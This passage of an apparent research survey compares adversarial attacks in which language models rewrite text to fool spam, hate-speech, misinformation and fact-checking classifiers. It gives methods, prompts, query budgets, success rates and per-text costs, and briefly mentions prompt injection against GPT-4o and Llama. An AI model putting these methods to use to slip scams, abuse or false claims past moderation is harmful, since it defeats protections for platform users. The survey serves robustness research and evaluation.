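The language model's advantage was the quality of its altered texts. Two people rated texts from all three attacks, which were run under the same limits. They gave the original label to 89.1% of LLM-Attack's texts, 78.3% of TextFooler's and 77.2% of BAE's, compared with 90.2% of unaltered reviews. They suspected that a computer had altered 13.0% of LLM-Attack's texts, 39.1% of BAE's and 56.5% of TextFooler's. Each percentage is consistent with 92 judgements, or 46 texts rated twice, so the sample was probably small.

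This design still uses many queries because the language model takes no part in ranking the words. The long film reviews in this test averaged 280 words. Ranking the words in one review takes about 280 queries, and testing 15 synonyms for each of the top 112 could take another 1,680. The filters reject many synonyms before the target scores them, but the total would still be far above the limit of 50 queries that Przybyła, McGill and Saggion set.

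*ChatGPT in threefold* (2025) introduces ChatGPT Tricker, which ranks the words in a text by importance and then prompts ChatGPT to alter the text. Its success rate against BERT was close to that of the best earlier attacks, and its texts were more fluent. However, ChatGPT also scored the fluency, and a model may score its own wording higher. The researchers then had ChatGPT classify the altered texts. Most of the English attacks failed, but more than 30% of those on a Chinese dataset succeeded.

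*Advancing text adversarial example generation using large language models* (Madrueño, Fernández-Isabel and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model first to paraphrase the text and then to change individual words. The attack uses the target's scores to find the most influential words, then prompts the model to replace them with synonyms, misspell them or insert neutral words beside them. In tests on short and full-length reviews, the researchers report that this fooled classifiers 29% to 85% more than the best of the other attacks they tried, while preserving the meaning about as well. Paraphrasing gives the attack a second starting point, which may help when no single-word change to the original text can fool the classifier. But the attack combines several kinds of change, so the overall gain does not isolate the effect of paraphrasing.

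### Rewriting from fixed instructions

*An LLM Can Fool Itself* (Xu, Kong and colleagues, 2023) describes PromptAttack, which uses the same language model as attacker and target. The user gives the model a text and its correct label, and asks for a new version that keeps the meaning but that the model itself would label differently. The method does not rank words.

The prompt also specifies what kind of change to make. Xu and colleagues wrote nine such instructions, three each for changing characters, words and whole sentences. One instruction is to add typos to up to two words, another is to replace up to two words with synonyms, and another is to paraphrase the sentence. The model writes one candidate for each instruction and receives no feedback on the results.

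A filter then checks each candidate. Typos and word changes may affect at most 15% of the words, but sentence-level rewrites have no such limit. The filter also requires a minimum BERTScore, which varies by task. BERTScore compares the embeddings of the words in two texts. If a candidate fails either test, the attack submits the original text instead, which normally counts as a failure.

Xu and colleagues improved PromptAttack in two ways. They included five examples of the requested change in the prompt, and they used an ensemble, which tries all nine instructions on each text and succeeds if any candidate fools the target. With both changes, PromptAttack succeeded against the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 on 75.23% of texts in SST-2, a standard set of sentences from film reviews. Without the examples, it succeeded on 56.00%. An existing collection of adversarial texts written against BERT-type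 models had a success rate of 33.04%.

No instruction came close to 75% by itself. With the examples in the prompt, typos fooled GPT-3.5 on 3.13% of SST-2 sentences, synonyms on 6.44%, paraphrases on 39.18% and changes of sentence structure on 48.87%. If the nine instructions had succeeded independently, together they would have fooled it on about 90% of sentences. The actual figure is lower, so several instructions must often have worked on the same sentences. The attack did less well on other tasks, averaging 48.34% across SST-2 and five sentence-comparison tests.

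Some of these successful attacks took little skill. GPT-3.5 changed its answer on 25.75% of SST-2 texts when the attacking model only added a meaningless user name to the end of the sentence. Many of the sentences were probably so close to the boundary between positive and negative that almost any edit could change the label.

The attacking model also has to be capable enough to follow the prompt. The five examples raised the success rate on SST-2 when GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-13B attacked themselves, but lowered it from 66.77% to 48.39% for the smaller Llama-2-7B. Each example had an arrow between the original sentence and its altered version. Llama-2-7B often copied this format and returned two sentences joined by an arrow, and the filter rejected many of these outputs.

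Two years later, *From Insight to Exploit* re-tested PromptAttack on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, using both improvements and switching off the filters. It failed almost completely:

| Task | GPT-4o | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 1.00% | 0.00% |
| Other spam | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 0.00% | 1.14% |
| Toxic comments | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| False political statements | 1.15% | 0.00% |

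The researchers attribute this to newer models being more robust to small changes. That is probably part of the reason, but the re-test changed the texts as well as the models. It left out SST-2 and used clear cases, such as comments labelled severely toxic and political statements with the worst rating from fact-checkers. A rewrite is less likely to change a model's label for these than for a lukewarm film review. The paraphrases' failure is also odd because another attack in the same study, which let the model choose how to rewrite the text, succeeded on at least a quarter of the texts in every task.

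### Reading the target's past scores

Struppek and colleagues gave their attacker models feedback on every attempt. They collected 643 Twitter posts containing hate speech against immigrants and women, and attacked a BERT classifier trained to detect hate speech in English. The attacker models were Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and OpenChat 3.5, all openly available models from 2023. They chose open models, noting that GPT-4 and Llama 2 refused the task.

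The prompt contains a definition of adversarial text, a request for a few inconspicuous character changes that will lower the hate score, and a list of every version so far with its score. The program submits each new version to the classifier and adds the result to the list. It stops when the score falls below 0.5 or after 50 updates. If an answer contains no usable text, the program prompts the model again, and it abandons the post after 25 such answers in a row.

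In half of the tests, the program also rejected any version that differed from the previous one by more than ten single-character edits. The last two columns of the results table are averages, and the edit figures cover only successful texts.

| Attacker model | Limit per update | Attack success rate | Updates | Total edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | none | 74.96% | 5.7 | 27 |
| Mistral-7B | 10 edits | 69.83% | 4.3 | 14 |
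| Mixtral-8x7B | none | 90.51% | 4.3 | 28 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10 edits | 76.82% | 5.0 | 16 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | none | 96.73% | 6.6 | 55 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 10 edits | 45.41% | 6.3 | 14 |

OpenChat had the highest success rate without the limit and the lowest with it, as its successes fell from 622 posts to 292. The prompt specified character changes, but OpenChat sometimes replaced whole words or rewrote the sentence. Replacing one long word can use up ten edits, and rewriting a sentence almost always takes more. The program would have rejected these versions and prompted the model again, often stopping only after 25 failures. Mistral-7B mostly made small changes, so the limit lowered its success rate by only five percentage points.

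The ten-edit limit applies to each update, not to the whole attack, so the average total can exceed ten. An attacker could in theory make 500 edits in 50 updates and replace the entire post. There was no other check on meaning, and some of OpenChat's rewrites reversed what the post said. Its 96.73% therefore includes posts that the classifier was right to accept. The results with the limit are more reliable because 14 to 16 character edits leave less room to change the message, though they still can.

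The models found several kinds of edit without being given a list of methods. They usually changed the offensive words by adding or removing letters and spaces or inserting symbols that look like letters. Mixtral often added asterisks. These are old methods, and the prompt had asked for changes to characters, so the experiment is better evidence that the models could apply known methods in the right places than that they could invent new ones.

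An average of four to seven updates is far fewer than the 166 queries TextFooler needed for a 20-word review. But the number of updates varied widely, and some posts took many more. The target was also a small, older classifier with no defence against misspellings. Since the prompt always included the past scores, the experiment can't show how much they helped. A model that tried again each time without them might have done nearly as well.

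### Diagnosing the decision and planning the rewrite

*From Insight to Exploit* presents an attack for decision-only access, Dynamic Deceptor, which replaces the missing scores with an explanation of the target's decision. It divides the work into four roles:

- A reasoning model reads the text and its label, and explains what probably led the target to choose that label.
- A planning model turns the explanation into instructions for rewriting that particular text.
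- A writing model follows the instructions and produces a candidate.
- A checking model rates the candidate's similarity to the original from 1 to 10.

In the main experiments, the same language model filled all four roles, with a different prompt for each, and was also the target.

Suppose the target labels a text message as spam. The reasoning model might point to phrases such as "free offer" and "limited time", and the planning model would write instructions for changing them. If the target still labels the new message as spam, or the message's similarity rating is too low, the reasoning model examines the failed candidate and the planning model revises the instructions. The attack continues for up to eight rounds. The reasoning model's explanation is only a plausible guess, because the model has no access to the target's internal calculations, even when both are copies of the same model.

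A simpler version, Static Deceptor, has no reasoning or planning model. After each failure, the writing model receives a standard message stating whether the candidate fooled the target and whether it was similar enough. It gets no other guidance on what to change.

If all eight rounds fail on a text, Dynamic Deceptor makes about 40 model calls and Static Deceptor about 25. In either case, only about nine of these calls go to the target, including the one for the original text. The researchers report that a notable share of attacks succeeded on the first attempt, so many texts need fewer calls.

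The researchers took 300 messages from a general spam dataset and 100 texts from each of the other four datasets. They attacked only the texts that the target had labelled correctly. The first four results columns in the table are for models attacking themselves. In the last column, GPT-4o filled the four attacking roles and Llama-3-70B was the target.

| Task | Dynamic, GPT-4o | Static, GPT-4o | Dynamic, Llama-3-70B | Static, Llama-3-70B | Dynamic, GPT-4o attacks Llama-3-70B |
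|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 51.5% | 25.3% | 63.5% | 74.0% | 53.1% |
| Other spam | 47.4% | 44.1% | 61.3% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 96.8% | 92.0% | 98.9% | 89.7% | 93.1% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 75.0% | 86.0% | 60.0% | 53.0% |
| False political statements | 65.5% | 63.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 60.9% |

These rates are far above PromptAttack's on the same texts. The researchers also tried a prompt injection, which leaves the text unchanged and adds commands to give a different answer. It succeeded on 38% to 100% of texts with Llama-3-70B, depending on the task, but on no more than 6% with GPT-4o. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to prioritize its operator's instructions over commands in a user's text, but that training did not protect it from rewritten texts, which contain no commands.

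Dynamic Deceptor's diagnosis and planning helped on some tasks but not others. With GPT-4o, it doubled Static Deceptor's success rate on spam text messages but was at most five percentage points ahead on the other four tasks. With Llama-3-70B, it did much better than Static Deceptor on toxic comments and worse on both kinds of spam.

Static Deceptor led on spam partly because Llama-3-70B, the checking model, gave high similarity ratings to rewrites that had lost much of the original text. When the researchers read the rewrites, they found that many were much shorter than the originals and kept only fragments of them. Llama-3-70B rated dissimilar pairs 1 or 2 and similar pairs 6 or more, with nothing in between, so the researchers set the minimum rating at 6. GPT-4o's ratings were steadier, and they set its minimum at 7.

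Small differences in the table mean little, because most of the percentages come from 100 texts or fewer. The paper also appears to report two of the GPT-4o results twice, with different values. Dynamic Deceptor's success rate is given as both 75% and 69% for toxic comments, and as both 65.5% and 59.5% for political statements. The 100% rates on political statements are due more to the target than to the attack. Llama-3-70B recognised only 69% of the false statements before the attack, so it was probably unsure about many of the rest.

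The Deceptors' success rates can't be compared directly with LLM-Attack's, because the Deceptors allow much larger changes to the text. LLM-Attack discarded any rewrite whose similarity to the original was below 0.9, as measured with the Universal Sentence Encoder, which produces embeddings of whole sentences. On the same measure, Dynamic Deceptor's successful rewrites had average similarities of 0.46 to 0.65 when it used GPT-4o, and as low as 0.10 when it used Llama-3-70B on hateful tweets.

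The researchers argue that such measures are misleading. In their example, one sentence calls a project a complete success and the other calls it a complete failure. The encoder scored the pair at 0.82, while GPT-4o rated their similarity at 1 out of 10. This is a fair criticism of the encoder, but it doesn't show that the Deceptors' texts kept their meaning. In the hate speech and toxicity tasks, many of those texts were less aggressive than the originals, which may partly explain the very high success rates there.

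The test in the last column is closer to a real attack, since an outsider often doesn't know which model a company uses. GPT-4o's rewrites fooled Llama-3-70B about as often as they fooled GPT-4o on every task except toxic comments, where the rates were 53% for Llama-3-70B and 75% for GPT-4o. The researchers conclude that success depends heavily on how well the attacker model writes.

Llama-3-70B is generally a weaker model than GPT-4o, but it fooled itself more often than GPT-4o fooled it on all five tasks. GPT-4o's stricter checking probably explains some of this. When Llama-3-70B attacked itself, raising the minimum rating from 5 to 7 lowered its success rate on spam text messages from 62.9% to 40.6%. Both the writer and the checker differed between the attacks, so the results can't separate the effect of better writing from that of stricter checking.

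Both attacks are cheap. With GPT-4o, Dynamic Deceptor cost an average of $0.070 per text and Static Deceptor $0.015. With Llama-3-70B, they took about 7 minutes and 1.5 minutes on one graphics card. At the GPT-4o averages, rewriting 1,000 spam text messages with Dynamic Deceptor would cost $70 and produce about 515 that fooled the target, or 14 cents per successful rewrite. Static Deceptor would cost $15 and produce about 253, or 6 cents per successful rewrite. Static Deceptor would therefore be better value for an attacker with many messages to try, but Dynamic Deceptor would be the better choice for getting a particular message through.

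## Do language-model attacks beat word substitution when queries are limited?

A language model can write a new version of a text before querying the target, while an attack like TextFooler uses its first queries to find out which words matter. The language model should therefore have the advantage when queries are scarce. Two studies tested this with fixed query limits. Przybyła and colleagues gave every attack the target's scores and allowed 50 queries per text. Bethany and colleagues attacked systems that return only a label and allowed 10. Language models did better in both studies, but their lead was small or absent on short texts, and the setup of the 10-query comparison heavily favoured them.

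### Turning rephrasings into small edits

Przybyła and colleagues call their attack TREPAT. They designed it after a 2024 shared task on attacking misinformation detectors, in which the one team that used a language model to rephrase texts got disappointing results. Their own preliminary tests pointed to a reason. A rephrased sentence usually contains several changes, although a good adversarial example may need only one, and every unnecessary change takes the text further from the original. TREPAT therefore treats the rephrasings as a supply of small edits, and a search program decides which of them to use:

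1. Split the text into sentences, and split long sentences again at dashes, quotation marks, commas and colons, as long as each piece keeps at least 60 characters.
2. Ask the language model for five rephrasings of each piece.
3. Compare each rephrasing with the original piece and list the differences as separate edits.
4. Discard any edit that only adds or only deletes words, and any that would change more than two-thirds of the piece or one-third of the whole text.
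5. Apply the remaining edits in different combinations and submit the results, until the target changes its label or the queries run out.
6. If the edits run out first, ask for new rephrasings of the best version so far and continue.

The comparison in step 3 uses the Wagner–Fischer algorithm, which finds the shortest series of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence of tokens into another. TREPAT then merges neighbouring operations into one edit. In the paper's example, the original is "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent." Gemma 2B, a small Google model, rephrased it as "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease." The comparison gives three edits:

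- "rise of" becomes "surge in"
- "is resulting in" becomes "has caused"
- "discontent" becomes "unease".

An attack that swaps single words, such as BERT-Attack, could not turn "is resulting in" into "has caused". The rule against pure additions and deletions exists because the language model can move a phrase, which then shows up as a deletion in one place and an addition in another. Applying only one of the two would lose or repeat information.

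Step 5 uses a beam search, as HotFlip does. In each round, TREPAT adds one more edit and keeps the five versions that most lower the target's probability for the original label. Suppose a classifier gives the food-prices sentence a 0.90 probability of being misinformation and flags anything above 0.5. The three versions with one edit score 0.84, 0.71 and 0.80, and the best version with two edits scores 0.58. The version with all three edits scores 0.46, so the classifier doesn't flag it. In this example, the search tests all seven combinations of edits, so it uses as many queries as trying every combination would.

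Beam search saves many queries when there are many edits. Twenty edits that don't overlap have over a million combinations. The search tests the 20 single edits, then only the 85 of 190 possible pairs that include at least one of the best five, and it narrows the choice again in every later round. Even so, 50 queries can be too few. A 700-word article might have 30 sentences, and with five rephrasings of each, the attack could collect hundreds of edits, too many to test even singly. Przybyła and colleagues therefore also tried TREPAT-simple, which inserts whole rephrasings instead of the small edits used in TREPAT-full.

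The beam search uses scores to choose which five versions to keep, so it would not work for a user who sees only "rejected". Przybyła and colleagues say they kept the need for scores on purpose, so that a platform could test its own filter with TREPAT but an outsider could not use it directly to attack that filter.

### Scoring the attacks

The study ranks attacks by the BODEGA score, the product of whether the label changed (1 or 0), semantic similarity and character similarity. The semantic similarity comes from BLEURT, a model trained to rate how closely two sentences agree in meaning. An attack's overall score is the average over all texts, with each failure counted as zero.

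The score favors small edits, as the food-prices sentence shows. Replacing "rise of" with "surge in" takes 6 character changes and makes the sentence 70 characters long, so the character similarity is 1 − 6/70 = 0.91. The full rephrasing takes 28 changes, so its similarity is only 1 − 28/69 = 0.59. If both versions changed the label and scored 0.9 for meaning, the single edit would get 0.82 and the full rephrasing 0.53.

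The penalty almost disappears in a long text. The same 28 changes in a 700-word article would leave the character similarity above 0.99. The score therefore favours small edits much more in a single sentence than in an article, which affects how the two versions of TREPAT compare.

### Results by length of text

The experiment used four misinformation tasks, whose texts differ greatly in length, and three word-substitution attacks as baselines. BERT-Attack had done best overall in earlier tests on the same benchmark. BeamAttack, one of the strongest entries in the shared task, also uses a beam search to choose its replacements. Przybyła and colleagues made the third, F-BERT-Attack, by removing BERT-Attack's word ranking, so it changes words in random order and can test a replacement with its first query.

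The table gives the BODEGA scores against BERT classifiers, with the share of texts whose label changed in brackets.

| Task | Average words | BERT-Attack | F-BERT-Attack | BeamAttack | TREPAT-full | TREPAT-simple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 24 | 0.231 (34.6%) | 0.226 (34.6%) | 0.171 (24.0%) | 0.231 (38.7%) | 0.156 (56.3%) |
| Fact-checking | 41 | 0.229 (30.9%) | 0.122 (16.8%) | 0.088 (10.1%) | 0.335 (44.4%) | 0.378 (64.4%) |
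| Rumours on Twitter | 320 | 0.027 (5.3%) | 0.029 (6.3%) | 0.031 (3.6%) | 0.118 (14.2%) | 0.099 (17.1%) |
| Hyperpartisan news | 709 | 0 (0%) | 0.073 (11.0%) | 0 (0%) | 0.172 (18.5%) | 0.265 (30.0%) |

On the short propaganda fragments, TREPAT-full and BERT-Attack tied. TREPAT-full changed a few more labels but altered more characters. BERT-Attack can rank all the words in a 24-word fragment and still have about half its queries left for replacements. TREPAT-simple changed the label of more than half the fragments but came last because its rewrites had an average semantic similarity to the originals of only 0.54.

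On the news articles, BERT-Attack and BeamAttack used all 50 queries on every article and never succeeded, while TREPAT-simple changed the label of 30%. Its successful texts stayed close to the originals, with an average semantic similarity of 0.90, because a few rephrased sentences are a small part of a long article.

However, BERT-Attack fails on articles mostly because of the ranking, not because of word substitution. Without the ranking, it had some success against all four types of classifier in the study: a BiLSTM (an older kind of neural network), BERT, and two sizes of Gemma. The next table gives the results on the 709-word articles in the same form.

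| Target | BERT-Attack | F-BERT-Attack | TREPAT-full | TREPAT-simple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 0 (0%) | 0.100 (15.3%) | 0.194 (20.8%) | 0.386 (43.3%) |
| BERT | 0 (0%) | 0.073 (11.0%) | 0.172 (18.5%) | 0.265 (30.0%) |
| Gemma 2B | 0 (0%) | 0.186 (27.8%) | 0.141 (15.0%) | 0.202 (22.5%) |
| Gemma 7B | 0 (0%) | 0.135 (20.0%) | 0.120 (12.8%) | 0.210 (23.3%) |

Against Gemma 2B, random word substitution changed more labels than either version of TREPAT. TREPAT-simple still had a better BODEGA score because its texts stayed closer to the original meaning, with a semantic similarity of 0.91 compared with 0.67. On the two Gemma models, TREPAT's lead on long articles therefore comes mainly from the quality of its texts. Human annotators also judged that TREPAT preserved meaning better than the word-substitution attacks did.

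Przybyła and colleagues report that TREPAT had the best score in 15 of 16 settings, which covered four tasks and four targets. That count includes a tie on propaganda against BERT and uses the better of TREPAT's two versions in each setting. BERT-Attack won the remaining setting, propaganda against Gemma 7B, by 0.250 to 0.238. TREPAT-simple alone beat all three word-substitution attacks in 12 settings, while TREPAT-full alone beat them in 12 and tied in one. An attacker could get most of the benefit of both versions by choosing between them based on text length, since TREPAT-simple lost on every set of propaganda fragments and won on every set of articles.

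### The number of queries and the choice of model

The advantage depends on the query limit. Przybyła and colleagues repeated the test with limits of 10, 50, 100 and 250 queries, averaging over all tasks and targets. Both versions of TREPAT were clearly ahead from 10 to 100 queries, which is about the range of a social media account's daily posts. BeamAttack began to do well at 250. The researchers had set its search to the smallest size its designers considered, but they did not redesign it to work with few queries, as they had done with BERT-Attack, and they expect that tuning could improve it. Word substitution may therefore be able to overtake TREPAT below 250 queries.

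TREPAT's settings were chosen on separate development texts. Of six instructions, the ones that worked best asked for an informal style for news and encyclopaedia text and a formal style for tweets. On the news articles, the informal instruction scored 0.178, compared with 0.142 for a plain request to rephrase. The rewrites from these two instructions had almost the same semantic similarity to the originals, so the gain did not come from looser rewriting.

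The size of the attacker model made surprisingly little difference. The researchers tried six open models from 2024, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. These are the BODEGA scores on the development texts, averaged over the four targets:

| Attacker model | Propaganda | Fact-checking | Rumours | Hyperpartisan news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.230 | 0.301 | 0.138 | 0.169 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.212 | 0.232 | 0.096 | 0.151 |
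| Llama 3B | 0.223 | 0.306 | 0.119 | 0.155 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.242 | 0.304 | 0.131 | 0.141 |
| Llama 8B | 0.237 | 0.304 | 0.101 | 0.158 |
| Gemma 9B | 0.254 | 0.304 | 0.129 | 0.141 |

The smallest model scored best on the two tasks with long texts, and the largest scored best only on propaganda. The scores were close, so the researchers chose OLMo 7B for the main experiment because its training is openly documented. Model size probably mattered little because TREPAT uses the model only to suggest plausible small edits and tests them itself. A weak model that suggests a few good edits among many bad ones can therefore do as well as a strong model. This may not hold for attacks that rely on the model to write the whole text, such as Dynamic Deceptor.

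Larger models may also have a disadvantage that smaller programs lack. Przybyła and colleagues found that language models often replaced crude or sensitive wording with euphemisms. Misinformation is full of sensitive topics, and the euphemisms differed so much from the original wording that TREPAT's filter removed most of them.

### Ten queries and only a label

Bethany and colleagues chose much harder conditions. Their targets were four fact-checking systems, each of which receives a short claim, retrieves evidence about it and decides whether the claim is true or false. An attack can succeed at either stage, by making the system retrieve the wrong evidence or by making it misjudge the right evidence, but the attacker sees only the final answer. Three of the systems use language models from about 2024:

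- Verifact searches Google and judges the evidence with GPT-4o-mini.
- ICL also searches Google, and judges with Qwen2-VL-72B, an open model from Alibaba.
- Perplexity's Sonar model searches the web and judges within a single commercial service.

The fourth, ClaimBuster, is an older system that looks for matching words in a database of earlier fact-checks.

The researchers took 500 political statements rated by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact and tried to make false claims pass as true and true claims pass as false. One copy of GPT-4o, the writer, reworded the statements. In two versions of the attack, a second copy revised the writer's instructions after each failure, using either the latest attempt or the record of all attempts. In a third version, called Attacker Only, the instructions never changed and the writer tried again. In later rounds, the program also raised the writer's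 temperature, which controls how much its wording varies.

A rewrite counted only if it fooled the target and passed four other checks. It had to score high enough on two embedding-based measures of similarity to the original, be labeled by GPT-4o as making the same core assertion, and be labeled by GPT-4o-mini as coherent.

The comparison attacks were CLARE, DeepWordBug, TextBugger and TextFooler, which change words or characters. The table gives the attack success rates.

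| | Perplexity | ICL | Verifact | ClaimBuster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before attack | 86.20% | 71.20% | 82.40% | 61.00% |
| CLARE | 0.46% | 3.90% | 1.46% | 26.56% |
| DeepWordBug | 0.23% | 1.97% | 1.46% | 10.82% |
| TextBugger | 0.00% | 2.80% | 1.94% | 22.95% |
| TextFooler | 1.16% | 3.09% | 2.18% | 23.93% |
| Language model, fixed instructions | 14.55% | 20.11% | 35.92% | 95.02% |
| Language model, instructions revised from latest attempt | 18.14% | 25.00% | 39.56% | 93.05% |
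| Language model, instructions revised from all attempts | 19.95% | 30.35% | 40.34% | 97.02% |

On the three modern systems, the full attack succeeded on 19.95% to 40.34% of claims, while no word- or character-level attack exceeded 3.90%. The success rates match a calculation that includes only the claims each system originally judged correctly, such as 86 of 431 for Perplexity. The paper's margins of error, up to 4.3 percentage points, assume 500 claims and so are slightly too narrow, but correcting them would change them by far less than the gap between the full attack and the others.

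ClaimBuster's 97% is a special case because the system often replied that it did not have enough information about a reworded claim, and the researchers counted that reply as an error. A platform that sent such claims to a human checker would not have been fooled. *CAMOUFLAGE* (Bethany, Vishwamitra and colleagues, 2025), a May 2025 version of the same study, reports an average success rate of 46.92% over four systems. Without ClaimBuster, the average would be about 30%. The 46.92% matches the average of the table's bottom row, so these results date from May 2025 or earlier, although the later paper appeared in April 2026.

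The successful rewrites were 28% to 54% longer than the originals, and their reading level rose from about eighth grade to college. They replaced direct wording with hedges such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially". The longer, vaguer text may have made evidence harder to find and to compare with the claim, and simplifying the claims before checking them blocked many of the attacks. But hedging also weakens a claim. It can be true that a senator reportedly took a bribe even if the senator didn't take one. The researchers calibrated their similarity thresholds on 200 pairs judged by people but did not have people check the successful rewrites, so some of the successes may be claims whose correct label had changed.

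### Why the gap is hard to interpret

Bethany and colleagues ran the four word- and character-level attacks against a surrogate, a RoBERTa classifier trained on an older set of PolitiFact statements, because these attacks need a probability from the target and the fact-checking systems return only "true" or "false". They then tested whether the results transferred to the real systems. The language model had an easier task because it queried the real systems directly and could keep trying until something worked.

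The surrogate was also a poor stand-in for the targets. It classified claims by their wording alone, while the targets searched the web for evidence. There is no particular reason why a synonym that raises RoBERTa's credibility rating of a claim would also change Google's search results.

The baselines also had a limit of 10 queries. If that limit applied to the surrogate, it removed the main advantage of using one. The claims averaged 103 characters, or about 17 words, so TextFooler would have used up its queries on deletions before replacing any words.

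Bethany and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven and offer the version with fixed instructions as a remedy. That version had the same access to the targets as the full attack, so the difference between the two isolates the effect of revising the instructions. Revision added 10.24 percentage points on ICL, 5.40 on Perplexity and 4.42 on Verifact. The gain on Perplexity, the most robust target, was only about half the gain on ICL, although the paper describes the gain as largest against the most robust systems. Each figure comes from a single run, and a second run would give somewhat different results.

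The version with fixed instructions can't show how much of the gap comes from rewriting whole sentences instead of from access to the target, although they argue that it does. It too submitted up to 10 rewrites of each claim to the real system and succeeded if any one of them worked. To separate the two effects, they would have had to submit just one rewrite per claim, written without feedback, or let a word-substitution attack query the systems directly.

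The paper lists several word-substitution attacks that need only labels, but leaves them out of the experiment because they change single words and target single classifiers. These limits may well make the attacks fail against a fact-checking system, but only a test could show whether they do.

Success rates for word-level attacks on ordinary classifiers vary widely. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared eight such attacks, with 100 queries per text. The paper's own attack first looks for a small set of words that keeps the label from changing. It masks other words at random, and if the label seldom changes while a certain pair of words remains, it targets that pair. It then replaces those words with others of similar meaning. Against BERT it succeeded on 47.5% of short film reviews but only 9.7% of the much longer Yelp reviews, and none of the other seven attacks did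 better on either. Against Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, its success rate on Yahoo questions was 93.5% when the model classified from a prompt and 46.2% after the model was fine-tuned. A word-level attack with direct access to Verifact or Perplexity might therefore do much better than 3.90% or hardly better at all.

### Tests on newer models

Studies with models or classifiers from 2026 each cover one kind of attack. Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested language-model rewriting in *EvoHarmBench* against recent systems prompted to act as content moderators. They collected 5,002 posts, including scams, abuse and spam, that had passed moderation on Chinese platforms and that users later reported. They sorted the posts into 229 groups with similar content and evasion tricks. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open Chinese model, rewrote the posts in a group according to a shared strategy. A program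 submitted the rewrites to the moderator, and the model used the results to propose a new strategy, which the program kept only if it scored higher.

After twelve rounds, 80.3% of the rewrites, on average, passed the seven leading models while keeping a harmful meaning that the checking model could recognise. The rate was about 73% for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 88.8% for GLM 5.1. If the attack submitted every post in every round, it used about 12 queries per post, close to the budget of Bethany and colleagues.

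These rates show that stronger models alone have not closed the gap, but they are not the usual attack success rates. The posts had already beaten one moderation system before the test, and the measure counts every readable rewrite that passes, whether or not the moderator would have flagged the original post. The main results also do not include a word-substitution attack, so they do not show whether a simpler program would have done as well.

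Word substitution still works very well for an attacker who can query freely. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), which repeats an earlier study of attacks on hate-speech detectors, TextFooler succeeded on 96.5% of texts against one moderation classifier and changed only about 13% of the words. But it needed an average of 296 queries per text, which would take an attacker about six days at 50 posts a day.

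### What a fair comparison has to hold equal

A fair comparison gives both attacks the same access to the same target. The TREPAT comparison meets this condition, since TREPAT and its rivals all saw scores from the classifier they were attacking, but the comparison on fact-checking systems does not. A language model that sees only labels should be compared with an attack that also needs only labels, such as LBA or PivotAttack. Neither Guo and colleagues, who designed LBA, nor Liang and colleagues included a language-model attacker in their experiments, so the two lines of research have not yet been compared.

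Comparisons should also give each attack the same query budget and test more than one budget. TREPAT led at 50 queries but no longer led at 250, and a study that reported only one of those limits would have missed the change. The count should start with the first query to the target and include queries used to rank words or on rewrites that fail the attack's own checks.

The rules for what counts as a valid rewrite can affect the success rate more than the choice of attack does. Two 2026 studies tested LeapAttack, a decision-only attack, on the same film reviews and the same type of target, with a budget of 100 queries. Liang and colleagues limited how many words an attack could change and report a success rate of 37.6%, while Guo and colleagues set no such limit and report 93.6%. The successful texts had 5.0% of their words changed in the stricter study and 17.0% in the looser one. This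 choice especially affects language-model attacks, because a cap on changed words rules out most paraphrases, while a check on meaning alone allows them. Wang and colleagues found that a language model supplying synonyms did worse than TextFooler once both were held to the same limits. A fair test would judge language-model and word-substitution attacks by meaning, preferably with human judges who don't know which program wrote the text.

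Compute is the condition that studies most often leave unspecified. The attack on fact-checking systems cost about $0.30 to $0.50 per claim and took 45 to 90 seconds. Against Perplexity, where it succeeded on one claim in five, that comes to $1.50 to $2.50 per successful rewrite. Bethany and colleagues estimate that running five rounds instead of ten would halve the cost and keep most of the successes. A word-substitution attack needs only a small model on the attacker's own machine, so for the same money it could try far more candidates on a surrogate before sending its first query to the target. TREPAT's results with a 1-billion-parameter model suggest that a language-model attack can be cheap too, at least when the target returns a score.

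## What changes when the attacker model is trained instead of prompted?

A prompted attacker model loses what it learned about the target when it starts the next text. Training stores that knowledge in the weights. The attacker rewrites thousands of texts, the target scores the rewrites, and a training program adjusts the attacker to produce more like the successful ones. Afterwards, the attacker may need only a few queries to the target per text, or none.

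### Training by reward

The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from a number, called the reward, instead of from examples of correct answers. A simple reward for an attacker is

R(x, x′) = F(x′) + w · S(x, x′)

where F measures how far the rewrite x′ fools the target, S is its similarity to the original x, and w is a weight that the experimenter picks. With decision-only access, F is 1 if the label changes and 0 if it doesn't. With score-based access, F is often 1 − p(y | x′), where p(y | x′) is the probability that the target gives the correct label y. The attacker then gets partial credit for a rewrite that only lowers the target's confidence.

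The result depends heavily on w. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives "The acting is superb" a positive score of 0.96, and the attacker can copy the sentence, paraphrase it or reverse its meaning. The scores below are invented, but sentences with opposite meanings often have similar embeddings.

| Output | Positive score | F | S | R if w = 0.5 | R if w = 4 | R if w = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
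| The acting is superb (copy) | 0.96 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 4.04 | **6.04** |
| The acting is first-rate | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.78 | **4.10** | 6.00 |
| The acting is dreadful | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.75 | **1.35** | 3.97 | 5.47 |

When the similarity term has a low weight, the sentence with the reversed meaning earns the highest reward, even though the classifier correctly labels it negative. When the weight is very high, leaving the sentence unchanged earns the most. The paraphrase that keeps the original meaning earns the highest reward only when the weight w is between 3.35 and 5.2, and this range would be different for other sentences.

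To update the attacker, the program samples several rewrites of the same text and compares each reward R_i with the group's average R̄. It then moves the attacker's weights θ in the direction

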